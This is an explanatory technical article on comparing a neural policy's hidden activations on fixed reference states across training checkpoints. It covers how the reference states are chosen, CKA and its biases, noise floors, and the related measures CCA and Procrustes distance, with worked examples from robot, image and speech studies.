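# Comparing a neural policy's hidden activations on fixed reference states to find what persists and what reorganises

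## The policy, its hidden units and the fixed set of states

A neural policy is a neural network that turns an agent's observations into actions. Many robots and game-playing programs use one. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, but an outside observer sees only changes in behaviour, such as a robot walking better or starting to hop. To look inside the network, researchers save copies of it at different points in training, feed every copy the same fixed set of observed states, and record how each hidden neuron responds. They then compare these responses, called hidden activations, to find which neurons or groups of neurons still respond as they did before.

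In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a policy is a mapping from states to actions. The aim of training is to find the mapping that collects the most reward over time. A policy can give a single action for each state or a probability for every available action, as a chess network may for every possible move.

### A small controller

Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot whose controller is small enough to describe in full. It takes in 48 observed numbers and gives out 8 motor commands, one for each driven joint. Between them lie two hidden layers of 150 units each. A unit is one hidden neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and passes on the sum if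 the sum is positive and zero if it is not. This last rule has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. With s for the observed state, the network computes:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁s + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

a = W₃h₂ + b₃

The three weight tables hold 7,200, 22,500 and 1,200 numbers, or 30,900 in all. The real output step also sets how much random variation to add to each command during training, but this doesn't change the hidden layers as described. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given state, so each state produces 150 activations in h₁ and 150 in h₂.

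This robot trains in phases, each with one task or reward. One phase rewards walking, the next turning on the spot, and the next hopping, and then the cycle repeats. The body and the learning algorithm stay the same throughout, and only the policy's weights pass from one phase to the next. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training, and the researcher chooses how often to save one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study of DeepMind's chess program, used a training run of a million steps with a checkpoint every thousand.

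### Activations as a table

The reference states are a fixed set of T inputs that every checkpoint receives. Passing them through one checkpoint and recording one hidden layer's activations gives the activation matrix X, with one row per reference state and one column per unit. For either hidden layer of the walking robot's policy, X has T rows and 150 columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, uses the same layout for networks in general. Two networks being compared may have layers of different widths, but they must receive the same inputs.

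Each row of X is the whole layer's response to one state, and each column is one unit's response to all the states. The column, as a vector, is called the unit's activation trace. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, defined what a neuron represents as its trace, because a table of its responses to every possible input would be infinite. With 1,000 reference states, each unit is a point in 1,000-dimensional space, and two units are alike when their vectors point the same way.

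Cosine similarity measures this. For traces u and v,

cos(u, v) = Σ uₜvₜ / (√Σuₜ² · √Σvₜ²),

where each sum runs over the T reference states. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The cosine formula is misleading when applied to raw ReLU activations, because activations that are never negative can't produce a negative cosine. Suppose two units have the traces (1, 2, 3, 4) and (4, 3, 2, 1) over four reference states. One rises exactly as the other falls, yet their cosine is 20/30, or about 0.67. Subtracting each trace's mean of 2.5 gives (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5), and the cosine becomes −1, which correctly reflects that the units change in opposite directions.

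Researchers therefore usually standardise each trace first by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The squares of a standardised trace add up to T, so its length is √T. For two standardised traces z and w, the cosine is then Σ zₜwₜ / T, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the original traces. Of the two steps, only subtracting the mean affects the cosine, because cosine ignores a vector's length. A unit whose activation never varies has a standard deviation of zero, so its trace cannot be standardised. Jhunjhunwala's group treats units with almost no variation as dead and leaves them out.

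### Why the weights do not settle the matter

Very different weights can compute exactly the same function, so comparing the saved weights directly can be misleading. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations that change a network's weights but not its outputs, and two of them apply to the robot's controller.

Reordering the units in a hidden layer does not change the policy's behaviour, as long as each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. The next layer receives the same sum with its terms in a different order. A layer of 150 units has 150 factorial possible orderings, about 6 × 10²⁶².

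The other is rescaling. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that this works for any activation rule, such as ReLU, in which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. For an input of 1.5, its activation is 2 and it contributes 6 to the next layer. If we multiply the incoming weight and the bias by ten and divide the outgoing weight by ten, the activation becomes 20 but the contribution is still 6. The unit plays the same role even though all its weights have changed by a factor of ten. Its raw trace is also ten times larger, but its standardised trace is identical, which is a good reason to standardise.

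Comparing weights can also miss a change in a unit's activation. If all the incoming weights of a second-layer unit stay fixed while the first layer keeps learning, the unit receives different inputs for the same state, so its activation changes.

### Why each policy's own experience does not settle it either

A rollout is a run of a policy in its environment. Because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches, two checkpoints meet different states in their own rollouts. Comparing activations recorded on those rollouts can therefore suggest that a unit has changed when only the states have. For example, a unit's activation might equal the torso's upward speed. It would stay near zero while the robot walks and rise and fall while the robot hops, so the recordings would differ greatly even though the unit computes exactly what it did before. The comparison can just as easily miss a real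 change, since a unit may respond quite differently in states that the new policy no longer visits.

A second problem is that a correlation needs paired values, and state number 12 of a walking rollout has no counterpart in a hopping rollout. Fixed reference states remove both problems. McGrath's team ran every AlphaZero checkpoint on positions from human games rather than from the program's own play, so that changes in how the program played could not alter the mix of positions. The robot researchers give a similar reason for running all their policies on one shared set of states.

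### The steps in order

The full method has eight steps.

1. Fix the reference states, and keep them in one order for every checkpoint.
2. Record activations, which gives one matrix X for each layer of each checkpoint.
3. Compare layers as wholes, for instance with CKA (centred kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two layers arrange the same inputs.
4. Choose the parts of a layer to follow. These may be the individual units or other directions in the space of activations.
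5. Match each part in one checkpoint with the part in another whose trace is most like it, usually under a rule that no part may serve twice.
6. Group the parts of a layer that respond together into regions.
7. Score persistence, meaning how well each matched unit, or each region on average, keeps its responses and its partners.
8. Test function: disrupt a region, or hold its weights fixed during further learning, and see what happens to behaviour.

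The order matters because each result depends on earlier choices. If the reference states include no hopping, a unit that responds only during hopping has a flat trace. The second step then discards it as dead, and no later step can restore it.

The first seven steps describe responses but don't identify what they are responses to, so researchers often add a linear probe. A linear probe is a linear model trained to estimate a named quantity, such as the height of the torso, from a layer's activations without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes as a general tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

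### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The meaning of a high similarity depends on where the two networks came from. This is easy to forget because the same arithmetic applies to any two activation matrices with the same rows.

In successive checkpoints of one run on one task, unit 37 in the later checkpoint developed from unit 37 in the earlier one. A researcher can therefore compare units by position, although nothing in training forces a unit to keep its old role. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of language models, notes that a common form of reinforcement learning updates every parameter, so a direction found before training is not guaranteed to stay where it was. Comparing checkpoints can show how learning proceeds. For example, Raghu's group compared each layer during training with its final form and found that layers near the input mostly settled first. However,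 high similarity between neighbouring checkpoints may mean very little if little training took place between them.

In a single run across several tasks, the reward changes between the walking and hopping checkpoints, but the network has also had more training, and either could have changed its activations. To separate these effects, the robot study trained control policies on one behaviour for the same number of phases. Earlier tasks can also have lasting effects. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned the two groups in the reverse order, and both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits.

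In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Despite nearly equal accuracy, their activations on a fixed set of 2,000 test images differed by an average of 0.139, measured as one minus the mean CKA of two layers, where 0 is perfect agreement. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the shared mixture. These differences would be easier to interpret alongside results from pairs that had learned the tasks in the same order and differed only in how their images were shuffled.

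Persistence does not apply to independently initialised runs, because they start from different random weights and never had anything in common that could persist. Unit 37 in one network has no special relation to unit 37 in another. Researchers can instead ask whether separate training runs arrive at similar solutions. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers from different starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each first-layer unit in one network, they looked for the most correlated unit in another. The best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one.

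Separately trained policies can differ more deeply than that. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks to solve the same maze, with the same architecture up to the output. One used DQN, an algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the choice of action directly. The maze was small enough to record activations for every state. The DQN network gave similar activations to states in equivalent positions in the maze, while the PPO network gave similar activations to states that called for the same move. A third algorithm, which learns expected rewards like DQN but gathers its experience like PPO, gave results like DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective caused the difference.

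### Where the practice came from

Researchers compared systems through their responses to the same inputs before deep learning existed. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace the idea to Shepard and Chipman's 1970 work in psychology and to representational similarity analysis, which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues set out in 2008. This method describes a brain region by how differently it responds to each pair of stimuli. Kriegeskorte's group used it to compare people and monkeys who had seen the same images, although there is no known one-to-one match between the cells in their brains.

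Researchers took up this approach in earnest for deep networks between 2015 and 2019. Li matched single units, Raghu compared whole layers, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). By 2018 researchers had begun to study policies in the same way. *Agent Embeddings* (2018) applied Li's correlations to networks that balance a pole. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues, 2021) plotted the hidden activations of a robot arm's policy at intervals through training, using states from three episodes in which the arm had picked up its object.

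## How the choice of reference states decides what looks stable

A unit can keep the same response to walking while its response to hopping changes, so whether it looks stable depends on which reference states the researcher chooses. Suppose a unit's activation equals the robot's forward speed at an early checkpoint, and forward speed plus twice the upward speed at a later one. Four walking states have forward speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and no upward speed, so the activations are (1, 2, 3, 4) at both checkpoints and their correlation is 1. Four hopping states alternate between forward speed 1 with upward speed 1, and forward speed 2 with no upward speed. The activations are then (1, 2, 1, 2) at the early checkpoint and (3, 2, 3, 2) at the later one, and the correlation is −1. All eight states together give a correlation of 0.58. Counting each walking state twice raises it to 0.73, although neither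 checkpoint has changed.

A unit can be called stable only relative to the set of inputs on which it was measured. Halvagal's group didn't have to choose a set because their maze was small enough for them to record every state. The states of a robot that observes 48 continuous quantities can't all be listed, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use.

### Where the states can come from

The simplest source of reference states is the rollouts of one policy. These states are realistic, but they over-represent the situations that policy tends to reach. McInroe's robot-arm states, for example, all came from successful episodes, so they included no failed grasps.

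Pooling states from all the policies, as the walking-robot study did, ensures that the reference set includes every behaviour. It can also make units look stable merely because their activations differ between behaviours. Suppose a unit's early trace is (0, 1, 0, 1) over four walking states and (10, 11, 10, 11) over four hopping states, and its later trace is (1, 0, 1, 0) and (11, 10, 11, 10). The correlation is −1 within each behaviour but 0.98 over the pooled states, because the difference between walking and hopping is much larger than the variation within either. Computing the correlation within each behaviour as well as over the pool reveals such changes.

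Recorded expert trajectories, such as the human chess games that McGrath's team used, mostly show competent behaviour, with few of the mistakes that a half-trained policy must recover from. Held-out examples of an old task, like Mutlu's 2,000 test images, are the most direct way to test whether a network still handles that task as it did before. However, they bias the comparison towards finding stability if the network has kept training on very similar examples.

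With synthetic states, a researcher can vary one quantity and hold the rest fixed, which separates quantities that always rise and fall together in real movement. But some of the resulting states may be impossible for the robot's body to reach. Training does little to constrain how the network responds to such states, so its responses to them may change a great deal without affecting behaviour.

Even a sensible synthetic set can hide or exaggerate a change. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU units that encode a direction, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle φ loses no information, because the next layer's weights can rotate to compensate. When the inputs are the four compass points, the dot product of the layer's responses to two neighbouring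 directions is sin φ cos φ. This ranges from 0, when each direction activates one unit, to 0.5, when each activates two units equally. For two opposite directions, the dot product is 0 at every angle. A reference set of only east and west would therefore show no change, while one with all four compass points would show a large change.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how much such choices matter in speech, where signal processing can recover the physical arrangement of vowels without using any of the networks under comparison. They tested how much more closely trained speech models reproduce that arrangement than simple spectral features do. In English, with 28 vowel categories available, this advantage was 0.0545, but two random choices of five categories gave advantages that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of categories, from 5 to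 28, made almost no difference.

The rule for including inputs also mattered. Raising the minimum vowel length from 0 to 100 milliseconds moved the result for Polish from −0.047 to −0.002, and a quick comparison of the vowels kept and discarded did not predict which languages would be affected most. Khaous and Wisniewski therefore advise researchers to report the whole set and the inclusion rule, and to repeat the analysis with other settings. The sizes of these effects are specific to vowels, but a robot researcher makes the same kind of decision when excluding falls or the first few steps after a reset.

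### A robot model on familiar and altered scenes

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that looks stable on one set of inputs but not on another. The policy, Pi0, is a pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It learned the simulated tasks of the LIBERO benchmark in sequence, ten tasks in each of four suites. During each new task, half of every training batch came from that task and half from a store of 1,000 frames per earlier task, a practice called replay. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every task.

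They tested each checkpoint on all the tasks learned so far, first in the familiar scenes and then in LIBERO-Plus, which varies seven aspects of the same tasks: camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, the robot's starting position, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Forgetting is the drop in a task's success rate between the checkpoint that had just learned it and each later checkpoint, averaged over those later checkpoints and then over the ten tasks. A negative value means the model improved.

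| Suite | Success when just learned, familiar | Success when just learned, altered | Forgetting, familiar | Forgetting, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

On familiar scenes the model forgot almost nothing. On altered scenes its success rate often fell to about zero after one or two further tasks. The drop on LIBERO-10 was only 0.16 because the success rate there was just 0.18 to begin with. The stored frames came only from familiar scenes, so replay kept training the model on the same inputs on which it later appeared stable.

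Ruiz and colleagues recorded trajectories in advance and fed the same frames to every checkpoint, ignoring the actions each checkpoint would have chosen. They compared activations after the vision encoder, after the multimodal stage (which combines images with the instruction), and inside the module that produces actions. That module refines random noise step by step into motor commands. They took its activations at the first step, which is the only one where every checkpoint receives the same input, although the activations there are also closest to noise.

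For each task, CKA measured how similar the activations of the checkpoint that had just learned it were to those of the final checkpoint. On familiar scenes, all three stages (vision, multimodal and action) changed little. The vision stage was nearly as stable on altered scenes, where its CKA was at most 0.02 lower. This was despite training having adjusted all of the vision encoder's weights, but only small added matrices in most of the rest of the model. The multimodal stage showed a small but consistent extra drop on altered scenes. The action stage changed most, and the amount of change varied most from task to task.

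The researchers disclose a weakness in this comparison in the appendix. The familiar trajectories came from the final checkpoint, while each altered trajectory came from the checkpoint that had just learned that task. No single rule for choosing checkpoints gave enough successful episodes, because the final checkpoint failed badly on altered scenes and some earlier ones did poorly on familiar scenes. The researchers call this difference in checkpoints significant and interpret the size of the CKA gap with caution.

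The paper gives two reasons to think that the different sources don't explain the result. First, the vision stage received the same frames and showed almost no gap. This is only partly reassuring, because later stages may be more sensitive to where a trajectory came from. Second, all seven kinds of alteration produced similar patterns across tasks and checkpoints, including on another measure that did not use recorded trajectories. But the same rule produced all the altered trajectories, and that other measure compares familiar and altered scenes at a single checkpoint rather than comparing checkpoints. A better test would be to record both kinds of scene with the same checkpoint on the tasks where that is possible.

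The researchers also trained linear probes to estimate the positions of the gripper and the object it was handling. Probes trained on familiar scenes did well when tested on familiar scenes but very badly on altered ones. For the object's position, their median R² on altered scenes was −1.32 at the multimodal stage and −3.33 at the action stage. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. New probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy. Of the three combinations of training and test scenes, training on familiar scenes and testing on altered ones gave the worst result in 96.6% of cases for the gripper and 92.9% for the object.

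Much of the information was therefore still present on altered scenes, but in a form that a readout trained on familiar scenes couldn't use. This mismatch between familiar and altered scenes appeared within nearly every checkpoint, so it cannot by itself explain why success collapsed later in training. The study covers only one model and one training run.

### When units outnumber states

Even when the reference states come from a well-chosen source, using too few of them makes CKA too high. CKA compares two tables, one for each network, of the similarities between every pair of reference states. The plain estimate includes each state's similarity with itself. When a layer has many units and there are few states, these self-similarities are far larger than the other entries, so the tables look alike even if the networks have nothing in common.

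Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. For M states and two layers of N units each, it simplifies to:

plain CKA ≈ N / (N + M + 1)

Two unrelated layers of 150 units, as wide as the walking robot's, would have a CKA of about 0.75 on 50 states, 0.13 on 1,000 and 0.015 on 10,000. A CKA of 0.75 on 50 states is therefore no evidence of similarity.

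The debiased version leaves out the self-similarities and rescales the rest. On unrelated random data it stays close to zero however many units there are, though it can fall slightly below zero by chance. Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with recordings from people's brains. When they shuffled the recordings to break the match with the images, the debiased score fell to zero but the plain score barely changed.

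Another remedy is to measure the chance level directly. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the rows of one activation matrix many times and take the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. They then rescale the observed score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If τ were 0.76, an observed score of 0.88 would become 0.5. The rescaled score shows whether two layers are related at all, which is rarely in doubt for two checkpoints of one run.

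For the robot-arm results, Ruiz and colleagues used plain CKA, computed for one scene at a time with one row for every five actions. Their episode length limits allow at most 44 rows in the shortest suite and 104 in the longest, while the vectors have a thousand or more dimensions. Real activations are correlated with one another, so chance agreement would be lower than the formula suggests, but it could still push all the scores towards 1 and make real differences look smaller.

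Debiasing corrects the average error but does not remove the scatter from one sample to the next. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, put a limit on that scatter for a close relative of CKA. If k and h are the two networks' centred similarity tables, and ⟨k, h⟩ is the average product of their matching entries over all possible pairs of inputs, the squared distance is

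CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩.

It is zero when the tables are identical. Xiong and colleagues prove that this quantity has an unbiased estimator and that CKA has none. "Debiased" CKA is thus only less biased. With N₁ and N₂ units in the two layers, the variance of their estimator is below

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

The constant C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions, so a robot with 48-dimensional observations doesn't need exponentially more reference states than one with 4-dimensional observations.

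For two layers of 150 units, ε is 0.033 with 50 states, 0.020 with 150, 0.0143 with 1,000 and 0.0134 with 10,000. Beyond a few hundred states, adding more barely lowers ε, because the unit terms contribute 0.0133 however many states there are. The researchers therefore advise using about as many states as units.

### Whether a whole layer is a sample of units

That advice assumes the recorded units are a random sample from a much larger population. This is realistic for electrodes in a brain, which pick up a tiny fraction of the cells. A researcher who records all 150 units of a robot's hidden layer and asks only about that layer hasn't sampled units. The unit terms then drop out, leaving ε = 1/M, so going from 1,000 states to 10,000 cuts ε tenfold instead of by about 6%.

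Correcting for missing units here would estimate the similarity of two imagined populations of unlimited size, rather than of these two layers. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that a CKA corrected only for sampled inputs is too low when researchers record a subset of the units. For equal layers, this CKA is about the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/N), where N is the number of recorded units and γ is the effective number of dimensions that the full population's activity occupies. With γ = 30 and N = 150, two perfectly aligned populations would score 0.84. The fully corrected value might interest someone comparing two training methods in general.

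Successive checkpoints violate a second assumption of both analyses, that the units of the two systems are independent draws, because the later checkpoint's units developed from the earlier one's. For a fully recorded layer at two checkpoints, the appropriate estimator corrects only for the sampling of states.

### Why consecutive states count for less

The formulas also assume that the M states are independent, but two states a fiftieth of a second apart in the same episode are nearly identical. Suppose two unrelated signals each have a correlation of 0.9 with their own value one step earlier, and this correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. A standard approximation for estimating the correlation between the two signals treats M consecutive states as equivalent to only M(1 − 0.9²)/(1 + 0.9²) independent ones. A thousand consecutive states then count as about 105, and the plain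 CKA of two unrelated layers of 150 such units rises from 0.13 to about 0.59.

Debiasing does not correct the inflated score, because it removes each state's comparison with itself but keeps the comparison with its near copy one step later. Ordinary shuffling also fails because it destroys the slow changes that caused the inflation. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve their dependence. For episodes of equal length, a researcher could shuffle whole episodes and keep the order within each.

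Taking fewer states from more episodes is simpler. For the measure that compared familiar with altered scenes, Ruiz and colleagues kept only 6 to 12 frames from each episode, about one per simulated second, because neighbouring frames were so alike. They did not thin frames this way for CKA.

### Inputs that resemble one another

Similarities between the inputs can also make two networks look alike, and adding more independent states does not solve this problem. Nearly any network will respond similarly to two almost identical observations, and most will respond differently to two very different ones. Two networks can therefore show the same pattern of similarity across states simply because both preserve some of the similarities and differences between the inputs.

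Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one. In the first layer, the random networks had a CKA of 0.99 with each other. The trained network and a copy trained further scored only 0.95, although they had far more in common. They used just 20 images, few enough for sampling bias to raise both scores as well.

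Their correction builds a third similarity table, K₀, from the raw inputs. For each network's table K, they find the multiple α that makes K − αK₀ as small as possible, then compute CKA on that difference. In the example, the random pair fell to 0.43 and the related pair to 0.72, which reversed their order. The correction works best near the input. In one test, they tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from random ones at eight successive depths. At the fourth, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, while plain CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth onwards, both versions failed almost completely.

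This correction needs care with a robot, because the observations mix joint angles, speeds and other quantities in different units, and rescaling one of them changes K₀ and therefore the corrected score. Shuffling rows, as Gröger and colleagues do, can't replace the correction, because agreement that comes from the inputs is a real relation between the two tables and so survives the comparison with shuffled data.

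Running networks with random weights on the same states provides a control that needs no model of the inputs. When Khaous and Wisniewski did this for speech, the random networks scored 0.50 against the known arrangement of vowels and the trained models scored 0.90, so more than half of the trained score required no training. For a robot, CKA between two untrained policies would show how much agreement the inputs and the architecture produce by themselves.

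Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two features always occur together in the inputs, networks may rely on them to different extents without the data showing it. For example, if forward speed and stride rate rise together throughout the walking states, a unit that switches from tracking one to tracking the other will look stable. Only states that separate the two, such as slow movement with quick steps, can show the change.

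### Whether similarity carries over to other inputs

The best evidence on whether a similarity result from one set of inputs holds for others comes from image models, and it is mixed. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for every pair among 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, and tested whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. This held more reliably for models trained on images without labels than for image classifiers or models trained on images with text. Pairs with very high or very low average similarity changed little between datasets, while pairs in the middle changed most. Architecture and size seemed to matter much less than the training objective.

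A trend across models can also fail to carry over to other datasets. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested the idea that image classifiers become more alike as they become more robust. Results on ImageNet1k, a standard image dataset, supported the idea, but for models trained on other datasets, similarity measured on ordinary images did not follow the trend.

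Rankings tend to hold up better than scores when the reference set changes. In the speech study, the ranking of all 27 representations correlated at 0.93 between two random choices of 14 vowel categories. With only five categories and the untrained controls left out, the correlation fell to 0.31. For a robot policy, this suggests that a comparison such as "the first layer changed less than the second" may hold on a new and varied set of states, but a score such as "the first layer's CKA is 0.9" probably will not.

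### Drawing the set twice

A researcher still needs to know how much apparent change the sampling of states can produce by itself. The most direct way to estimate this noise floor is to draw two reference sets, A and B, from the same source. Each episode should go entirely into one set or the other, so that near copies of a state don't end up in both.

When the same checkpoint is run on sets A and B, any difference between a summary computed within A and the same summary computed within B is due to sampling. One such summary is the correlation between two units of the layer, and a layer of 150 units has 11,175 such pairs. A unit's trace on A can't be correlated with its trace on B, because the rows do not correspond. Running the checkpoint twice on A doesn't show the effect of sampling either, because the activations are identical and the CKA is exactly 1.

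Suppose two units have a true correlation of 0.5. With 1,000 independent states, estimates from two separate draws typically differ by about 0.03. If the states carry only as much information as 105 independent ones, the typical difference is about 0.10. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 between checkpoints would therefore stand out from sampling noise with 1,000 independent states, but not with the equivalent of 105.

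To apply the floor, the researcher computes the summary for the earlier checkpoint on A and the later checkpoint on B, then checks whether the two differ by more than the earlier checkpoint's own summaries on A and B. Repeating this with many random divisions of the episodes gives a range of differences for an unchanged network. A change larger than nearly all of that range counts as reorganisation. Using the same states for both checkpoints can reveal smaller changes, because part of the sampling error cancels. For a score that compares two checkpoints, such as CKA, the researcher can compute it on A and again on B, and the gap between the results shows how precise the score is.

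Khaous and Wisniewski used a similar check on their vowel measurements. They split the recordings in half by utterance, correlated the results from the two halves and adjusted for the smaller size of each half. Reliability ranged from 0.968 to 1.000 across fifteen languages. They add that a systematic error would appear in both halves and leave the reliability high.

A common shortcut is the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by drawing repeatedly, with replacement, from the one already collected. Xiong and colleagues recommend it for estimating the error of their distance but warn that it is unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero. The true distance is zero when a network hasn't changed, so a second set of real episodes is the safer basis for a noise floor. Even that floor covers only variation within the chosen source. For example, two sets of walking episodes can give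 nearly identical results for a unit whose response to hopping has completely changed.

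## Measuring change in a whole layer

A layer-level comparison reduces two activation matrices to one score. Let X hold a layer's activations at one checkpoint and Y its activations at another, with the same T reference states as rows. The researcher first centres both matrices by subtracting each unit's mean from its column, so every column sums to zero.

The right score depends on which differences matter. For example, the order of the units has no effect on the policy, so a useful measure should not depend on it. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the activations doesn't change the score.

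In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual transformations in a hierarchy. Reordering the units is one kind of orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation or reflection of activation space that keeps all distances between states. Orthogonal transformations are one kind of invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions more than others, as long as another linear map can undo it. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every activation by the same positive number, is an invertible linear map too. A measure can't detect a change to which it is invariant, so each added invariance reduces the range of changes it can detect.

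### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other. It then repeats the search, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same layer. Two layers of 150 units give up to 150 correlations, which are commonly summarised by their mean.

CCA is invariant to any invertible linear map applied to a layer's activations. Raghu's group argued that this invariance is desirable because the next layer begins with a linear step, which could undo the map and leave the network's output unchanged.

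Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections to measures that are unchanged by invertible linear transformations of the activations, such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA). First, they proved that if the activations have as many independent directions as there are states, every such measure gives the same score, whatever the activations are. Two unrelated layers of 150 units, compared on 100 states, would normally have canonical correlations of exactly 1. Second, CCA gives every direction the same weight, however much the activations vary along it. This variance matters in practice because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar high-variance directions.

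Two variants reduce this problem. SVCCA, which Raghu's group introduced, first keeps just enough of the highest-variance directions to account for a fixed share of the total variance, then applies CCA to them. It is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map doesn't change which directions are kept. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of one layer's activations. Its weights depend on the individual units, so it isn't invariant even to rotation.

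### CKA and Procrustes distance

Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F),

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one unit of Y and one unit of X, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances of all pairs of units.

Comparing states instead of units gives the same number. XXᵀ is a T × T table of dot products between the layer's responses to every pair of states, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other checkpoint. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding up the products gives ‖YᵀX‖²_F. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables. It is invariant to orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling, but not to invertible linear maps in general.

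Orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating or reflecting Y to fit X as closely as possible and measuring what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over orthogonal Q of ‖X − YQ‖_F

The best fit has an exact solution,

d² = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*,

where the nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the researcher first divides X and Y by their own Frobenius norms, this becomes d² = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*. The distance then runs from 0 for a perfect fit to √2, and uniform scaling no longer affects it.

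Three hypothetical changes show how much these measures can disagree. The first two start with a layer of two uncorrelated units with equal variance. In the later checkpoint, the first change rotates the units by 45 degrees, and the second triples the activation of one of them. In the third, a layer's activity has eleven uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 100 and ten with a variance of 1 each. The high-variance direction stays the same, and ten new directions, unrelated to anything in the earlier layer, replace the other ten.

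| Change | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One unit tripled | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Ten of eleven directions replaced | 0.09 | 0.999 | 0.43 |

Tripling one unit's activations lowers CKA to 0.78, even though the policy can stay the same if the unit's outgoing weights shrink to compensate. Standardising each unit's trace first removes this effect, but CKA is then no longer invariant to rotation. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both rotation and separate scaling of each unit is invariant to every invertible linear map, which CKA on standardised traces is not.

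In the last row, CKA barely drops when ten directions are lost because it weights each direction by the square of its variance. The unchanged direction has a variance of 100, so it contributes 10,000, while the ten lost directions would have contributed 10 in total.

### What a high score means

A CKA close to 1 means that the reference states are arranged in nearly the same way at both checkpoints along the directions in which the activations vary most. Individual units may still respond differently, since a rotation can change every unit's response without changing CKA. There may also be large changes in low-variance directions, on which the policy's actions may depend.

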